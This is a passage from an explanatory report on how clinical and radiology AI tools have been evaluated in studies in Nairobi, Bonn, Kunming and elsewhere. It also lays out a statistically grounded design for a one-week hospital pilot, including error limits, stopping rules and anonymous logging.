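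These error rates are very high, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only a little more often than expected by chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). This disagreement affects both groups, so it is more likely to have hidden part of the difference between the groups than to have created it.

A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, because the tool asks for missing details. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer would look worse than one who did. So some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, is probably in the notes and not in the care.

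### What the first month would have shown

Penda treated the first month as a period for clinicians to get used to the tool. During that month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% lower, and both differences could have been due to chance. Researchers who ended a pilot then would have concluded that the tool made little difference.

At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then coached clinicians individually, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others.

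Clinicians who saw the warnings also began to trigger fewer of them. The share of visits in which the tool's first response to any step was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group that did not see the warnings. Without the second group, a change of season or simpler patients could have explained the fall. The clinicians probably learned both to treat patients better and to write in ways that avoided red responses.

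The study cannot separate the effects of practice from those of coaching, because they happened together, and Penda also repaired the software in the same period. When many clinicians started using the tool at once, responses slowed so much that the advice came too late to be useful, which had not happened in testing. The Bonn server never handled more than two requests at a time, so it has not yet been tested under heavy use.

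The comparison group also showed that visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. The survey would not have revealed this difference. All 36 clinicians who answered the survey said that the tool improved the quality of their care.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients had no follow-up answer. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

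OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and the tool ran on an OpenAI model. An independent test was therefore useful, and one was already under way.

### The trial that followed

In March 2025, PATH, a global health nonprofit, announced a randomised trial of the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

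Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that treatment failed for fewer patients with the tool, when it failed for slightly more. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

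The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied widely between clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. In Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in some clinics than in others, for instance because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted analysis compares patients within the same clinic.

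The groups were this unbalanced despite random assignment and nearly 10,000 patients. With 22 doctors and one week, the mix of cases in Bonn could easily have been just as unusual.

Like the earlier study, the trial found better records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate if the clinical officer had used the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high. The earlier study also found longer visits, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Together, the two studies give good evidence that the tool improves what clinicians write down, but evidence that patients recover better is still missing.

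The trial was too small to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure, because treatment failure is rare. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. At the trial's pace, enrolling that many would take more than three years.

Comparing groups is an even weaker way to find rare harm. Seventeen patients in the group without the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 14 in the group with it. Independent reviewers linked none of these cases to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not establish that care with the tool is equally safe.

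Reviewing the advice directly is more informative here. Experts checked 1,000 responses that came with a red warning and judged 42 (4.2%) to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites an earlier study in 16 Kenyan clinics that found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, though no patient came to harm as a result. In the first Penda study, the clinics' own safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. This is consistent with reviewers finding harmful advice, because bad advice often does no damage and staff file reports mostly when something has gone wrong.

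The two groups also shared clinics, so officers with the tool could pass on what they had learned to colleagues without it. A configuration error briefly gave some officers in the other group access to the tool. Both would make the tool look less effective than it is.

### Comparison groups in radiology

The largest recent claim about radiology comes from a company, Aidoc, which released preliminary results on 30 November 2026 for First Read, its system that drafts reports directly from the images. According to the announcement in Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which reports had started from a draft.

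The reviewers found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc presents these differences as reductions of 45% and 31%. In absolute terms, the drafts would prevent one such discrepancy for about every 50 CT reports or 67 chest X-ray reports, which would still be a large benefit in a busy department.

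Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of two percentage points, even if each group had only 2,000 CT scans. By contrast, reviewers in the Northwestern study compared only 400 drafted reports with 400 others. At First Read's chest X-ray rates, that would mean about 13 discrepancies in one group and 19 in the other, too few to show a reliable difference.

Neither a large sample nor blinded reviewers can correct for differences between the groups. As at Northwestern, radiologists may have used the drafts mainly on straightforward scans, and the better radiologists may have adopted First Read sooner. The company selling the product released the figures, so they deserve less weight than a published trial until others can examine how each scan came to have a draft. First Read is still an investigational product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a breakthrough designation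 in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), but this offers a faster review, not approval.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied report checking, which is closer to what the Bonn model does, because the model reads only text. The study collected 95,582 ordinary reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists found at least one error in 4.6% of them. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, caught 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

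That is far better than in the earlier tests on real reports, where 6% to 57% of alarms were correct. The figures imply about one false alarm for every 190 error-free reports. At that rate, roughly two thirds of alarms would be correct even if only 1% of reports contained an error, so a nightly check of finished reports would be worthwhile.

There are reasons to wait for a second study before relying on this result. The two radiologists agreed with each other less (kappa 0.78) than the model agreed with their final joint verdict (about 0.94, based on the published figures). Each would also have needed around 1,600 hours to read the reports at a minute apiece, about the pace of the three radiologists who later took a timed test. The first two may have read much faster and overlooked errors that the model also missed.

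In the timed test, the model correctly categorized 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the three radiologists. It took 6 seconds per report, while they took about a minute. All 300 reports in the test contained an error. At a second hospital, with 44,839 reports, the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity was 94%, compared with 98% at the first.

The Kunming study is large, but it is a controlled test on old reports. No radiologist received an alarm while working, so the study cannot show how many alarms radiologists would act on, or whether they would read their own drafts less carefully once they knew a program was checking those drafts.

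### What the extra time costs

The dates of longer and better-controlled studies only partly support their reputation for appearing after the model they tested is out of date.

| Study | Model | Data collection | Comparison group | Months from last data to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 week, July 2025 | None | 9 |
| Magdeburg | Llama 3.2 | Survey 2 months after the March 2025 launch | None | About 10 |
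| Mayo Clinic | GPT-5.2 | 2 months, to February 2026 | None | 4 |
| Boston | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others | 14 months, to January 2025 | None | 19 |
| Nairobi, first study | GPT-4o | 11 weeks, to April 2025 | Clinicians without the tool | 3 |
| Nairobi, trial | GPT-4o | 12 weeks, to July 2025 | Clinicians without the tool | 11 |
| Kunming | Qwen3 | Reports from 3 months, to May 2025 | Three radiologists, on 300 reports | 17 |

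The Bonn results appeared nine months after a single week of use, and the Nairobi trial's results appeared eleven months after twelve weeks of use. Another two or three months of data collection in Bonn would have made the results somewhat older at publication, but most of the delay came from analysis, writing and review, which a short pilot also needs.

Labour is a larger expense in a trial than the model. Research assistants in Nairobi screened 17,626 patients, obtained written consent and followed people up, and experts judged the outcomes. The model cost 4 cents per patient. A radiology department that wanted a comparison group would not need consent forms on that scale, but somebody would have to review the reports, and such departments are short of radiologists' time.

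The age of the model still matters. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so it was two years old when the trial was published, and clinicians at Mayo Clinic had already been using GPT-5.2 for months. The version tested is also uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues say it was the May 2025 release, but enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. They call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

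Some findings will become outdated sooner than others. Experts judged 4.2% of the warnings unsafe, but that figure applies to one version of one model. In the first Nairobi study, clinicians left most of the serious warnings unresolved until someone coached them. That behaviour has more to do with busy people and interruptions than with the model, so a hospital that installs a better model will probably see it again.

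## How can a one-week pilot be designed to establish more?

In clinical research, a pilot is preparation for a larger study. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, extended the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials to cover pilots. They define a feasibility study as one that examines whether a larger trial can be done, whether it should be, and how. A pilot is a feasibility study in which researchers run all or part of the trial on a smaller scale. They advise against using a pilot to test whether a treatment works, because pilots usually have too few participants.

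A pilot can still supply numbers that the larger study needs. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* quotes UK Medical Research Council guidance that researchers should ask whether they can safely make assumptions about the size of the effect and how much results vary. For a writing tool like the one in Bonn, researchers would need the error rate per output, the similarity between outputs from the same doctor, and the variation in writing time. The Bonn paper gives none of these.

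Eldridge and colleagues also recommend making the decision about whether to proceed part of the design, for example by setting in advance which results would lead the researchers to go ahead, go ahead with changes, or stop. Nowak and colleagues report no such criteria, so readers cannot tell how many critical errors would have kept the hospital from rolling out the service.

*Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticises studies that are called pilots only because they are small or took place in one centre, with no main study planned. This criticism partly applies to the Bonn pilot. On the technical side, though, it was a proper feasibility study, because the team had to find out whether it could get the approvals, keep the server isolated and serve a department for a week.

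### The checklists and the Bonn paper

The CONSORT extension is for randomised pilots, but Lancaster and Thabane (2019), in *Guidelines for reporting non-randomised pilot and feasibility studies*, recommend it for other pilots too, without the items that do not apply. Three newer checklists are specific to AI:

- DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, developed it with 151 experts. It suits Bonn's guideline template better than the grammar template, which supports no clinical decision.
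- TRIPOD-LLM covers medical studies of language models in general, with some items only for studies in care settings. It comes from Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, who plan to keep updating it.
- MI-CLEAR-LLM, which radiologists lead, covers the details that affect a model's output. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, updated it to include models that hospitals run themselves.

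The table compares some of their items with the Bonn paper.

| Guideline | What researchers should report | Bonn paper |
|---|---|---|
| Eldridge and colleagues | The reason for the number of participants | No reason given |
| Vasey and colleagues | How they recruited and trained users | A compulsory AI course; nothing on recruitment |
| Vasey and colleagues | How often people used the system | Collected in bands, not published |
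| Vasey and colleagues | How often significant errors occurred, and why | Number of users reporting errors; no causes |
| Vasey and colleagues | How users' performance changed with experience, or why nobody measured it | Neither |
| Gallifant and colleagues | The protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none | Only the ethics approval number |
| Park and colleagues | The exact model version and the source of its weights | Name, size and compression method |
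| Park and colleagues | The temperature and the number of attempts per input | Neither |

The paper doesn't specify which version of DeepSeek-R1 the doctors used, which matters because DeepSeek released an update in May 2025, two months before the pilot.

The Bonn study did better on prompts, printing them for all ten templates. Park and colleagues recommend publishing the exact text in a form that can be copied, because small changes in wording can matter. In one radiology study, asking a model to "calculate" a category for a liver finding gave substantially different outputs from asking it to "determine" it. The Bonn appendix does not meet this standard because its prompts are translated, and it omits the list of 100 diagnosis codes.

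Poor reporting is common in this field. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 22.8% the number of attempts and 41.1% the full prompts. Studies gave full prompts less often after TRIPOD-LLM appeared (30.3%) than before (51.6%), although the later period covered only about five months. The newest checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), has 44 items and came out only two months before the Bonn paper.

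Vasey and colleagues warn that following the DECIDE-AI checklist does not show that a study's methods are good, and a team that never looked for errors could satisfy an item by reporting that it had not looked.

### A regulator's own pilot

In 2024, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, began a pilot called AI Airlock, in which companies try out AI medical products under its supervision. One of the first products was Philips software that drafts the impression of a radiology report, the task with the lowest quality rating in Bonn. The MHRA uses the pilot to learn what evidence it should require for such products. A hospital could likewise use its one-week pilot to find out whether its method of counting errors works, in addition to whether doctors like the tool.

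### What 550 outputs could show

If the same 22 doctors each generated five outputs a day for five days, they would produce 550 outputs. If reviewers checked every output and found no critical errors, the 95% upper limit on the critical error rate would be about 0.5%.

This assumes the outputs are independent. With 25 outputs per doctor and a modest within-doctor correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The 550 outputs are then equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.2%. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the limit doubles.

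| Outputs reviewed, with no critical error found | Effective number | Upper limit | Upper limit if reviewers catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550, independent | 550 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| All 550, correlation 0.05 | 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Random 220 (ten per doctor), correlation 0.05 | 152 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The limits assume that all the outputs come from one template. If the doctors spread the 550 outputs evenly over ten templates, each would have 55, and the limit for each would be at least 5.3%. The hospital should therefore spend the week on one task. Impressions are the obvious choice, since more users in Bonn reported critical errors for them than for any other template. The hospital can leave the other templates until later, or keep them available outside the study.

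### Before the first day

The hospital should start with a controlled test on about 100 old reports. Some should include details that could mislead the model, such as an indication about one organ when the important finding is in another. If the model fails badly, the team can fix the prompt before using it on current patients' reports.

The reviewers can use the same outputs to agree on what counts as a critical error. Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers who label outputs should publish their instructions with examples. The definition in the Bonn paper's methods section, which depends on possible harm to the patient, would do. Examples make the borderline cases easier:

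| Draft impression | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a blood clot in the lung that the findings describe | Critical | The patient might go untreated |
| Puts a kidney tumour on the wrong side | Critical | A surgeon might plan for the wrong kidney |
| Recommends a biopsy that nothing in the report supports | Critical | The patient might have a needless procedure |
| Mentions mild wear in the spine that the findings do not describe | Error, not critical | The patient's care would be the same |
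| Repeats the findings at twice the necessary length | Not an error | This belongs with the editing burden |

The team should then fix the model version, prompts and temperature for the week, and publish the plan. Thabane and Lancaster (2019) advise on how to write one in *A guide to the reporting of protocols of pilot and feasibility trials*. Vasey and colleagues accept changes to a system during early testing if researchers report them, which is sensible over several months. But changing the prompt midway through a five-day pilot would split the data into two small samples, so only a dangerous fault should justify a change.

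### During the week

Each doctor should use a fixed set of reports, such as the first six of the shift, rather than choosing which to include. One of the first two, picked at random, gets a draft impression from the model, and the doctor writes the other impression unaided. The remaining four all get drafts, making five drafts per doctor each day. A doctor may refuse a draft, but the log should record the refusal.

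The software times the first two reports, from the end of the findings to the finished impression, including any wait for the model. This gives 110 timed impressions with the tool and 110 without it. If writing times have a standard deviation of two minutes, the average saving would have a margin of error of about 32 seconds, or more if the saving varies widely between doctors. That is precise enough to check the three-minute saving that doctors in Bonn estimated, but not to reliably detect the 29-second saving measured at Northwestern.

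Vasey and colleagues consider a comparison group optional at this stage, because small studies rarely have enough participants to measure an effect. The timed comparison is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no extra work and replaces the least reliable question in the Bonn survey.

The log should include every request, even when the model returns nothing. Huang and colleagues want failed outputs reported routinely. Doctors who dislike a draft may also ask for another, and if the log keeps only the last version, the error rate will exclude the worst drafts.

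Each draft should have a button for reporting a critical error immediately, so that the count does not depend on memory. Someone who is not a participant should review these reports the same day.

A pilot can test output consistency overnight, when nobody needs the server. Running 30 of the week's reports ten times each takes about five hours at the speed recorded in Bonn.

On Friday, the doctors fill in an anonymous survey that does not collect email addresses. It can repeat Bonn's ratings of quality and editing effort so that the two pilots can be compared. Only doctors who used the tool should rate it.

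### Checking the reviewers

Two experts and a tie-breaker, all blinded, then judge the 220 randomly selected impressions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, requires expert checking and a measure of agreement between experts.

Finding no critical errors means little if the reviewers miss them, so the team should mix in 20 more impressions with planted critical errors. If the reviewers catch 16, their detection rate is 80% (95% interval 56% to 94%), and the upper limit on the critical error rate for a sample with no errors found rises from 2.0% to about 2.4%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the 2.4% limit is probably still a little low.

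For every critical error in a real draft, the team should also read the signed report to see whether the radiologist's review caught and removed the error. If the error is still there, the department has to correct the report and tell the treating doctor, so the team should check promptly, before it starts writing the paper.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The hospital could adopt this rule for the 220 reviewed impressions: expand if the panel finds at most two critical errors, repeat the week with changes if it finds three to eight, and stop if it finds nine or more. The table gives the probability of each decision at different true error rates, assuming the outputs are independent and the reviewers miss no critical errors.

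| True error rate | Expand | Repeat with changes | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| 2% | 18% | 78% | 3% |
| 3% | 4% | 74% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 22% | 77% |

A template that makes a critical error in 5% of drafts would almost never pass, but one with a 1% rate would fail more than a third of the time. A hospital that considers 1% acceptable should review more outputs or allow more errors. Clustering makes the decisions less reliable than the table's figures, and missed errors make the rule too lenient. If reviewers catch half the errors, a template with a 2% rate has a 62% chance of passing, the same as a template with a 1% rate and perfect reviewers.

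The numbers two and nine reflect a judgement about acceptable risk, and the hospital could defend others. It has to set the numbers before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons to count three errors as two.

The department should pause the pilot immediately if a critical error reaches a signed report or if text from one patient's report appears in another's. After a critical error, the pilot should stay paused until the department knows how the error got into the report.

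Other criteria concern the pilot itself. If the reviewers catch fewer than 16 of the 20 planted errors, the hospital should not expand just because they found no other critical errors. If the doctors produce fewer than 440 of the planned 550 drafts, the team should find out why before planning anything larger. Expanding should mean a longer study or a second department, because the critical error rate could still be as high as 2% even if the reviewers find none during the week.

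### The cost in clinicians' time

The main cost is reviewing, and the estimates below assume three minutes to compare an impression with its source.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | 100 outputs × 2 reviewers × 3 minutes | 10 |
| Main review, with planted errors | 240 outputs × 2 reviewers × 3 minutes | 24 |
| Settling disagreements | 30 outputs × 6 minutes | 3 |
| Comparing repeated runs | 300 outputs × 1 minute | 5 |
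| Participants' briefing, survey and extra clicks | 22 doctors × 45 minutes | 16.5 |
| Total | | 58.5 |

This is about a week and a half of work for one person, and specialists who are already short of time would do most of it. Reviewing all 550 outputs would add 33 hours and lower the limit for a clean result from 2.0% to 1.2%, which doesn't seem worth the extra time in a first pilot.

Whether 58.5 hours is a lot depends on how much time the tool saves. A department that writes 200 impressions a day would recover those hours in six working days if each draft saved three minutes, or in about 36 working days if each saved 29 seconds. Either is much better than rolling out a dangerous tool or abandoning one that works.

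### Counting outputs without monitoring staff

A hospital can count outputs even under a ban on monitoring staff, like the one in Bonn, but the plan has to make monitoring impossible in practice as well as forbidden.

The simplest method is to log only totals for the whole group. If every doctor generates 25 drafts, the team knows the number per doctor without knowing who wrote which draft. It cannot measure the correlation within doctors, but it can calculate the upper limit on the critical error rate for several plausible correlations. If reviewers check all 550 outputs and find no critical errors, that limit is 0.5% with no correlation, 1.2% with a correlation of 0.05 and 1.8% with 0.1.

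A better method is for each doctor to draw a random code from a box, with nobody keeping a list. The log then shows that 25 drafts came from the same person without naming that person. With only 22 people, other details can still identify someone. Two of the participants in Bonn were senior attending radiologists, so recording job titles would narrow their drafts down to two people. The log should record the day but not the hour, which could identify whoever was on call, and the review copies should leave out the signature. The reports will still contain clues such as a favourite phrase, so the reviewers should ideally come from another hospital, if the data protection officer agrees.

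Vasey and colleagues regard users as study participants, so the doctors could consent, like patients in a trial, to one week of counting for this purpose alone. The works council could give written approval to rules stating who sees the log, when the team deletes it, and that no manager may use it to assess anyone.

If the hospital deletes chats after 30 days, as Bonn does, the team should draw the random sample on the last day of the pilot. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each item needs 12 hours for the 220 drafts and the planted errors, which is feasible within the month.
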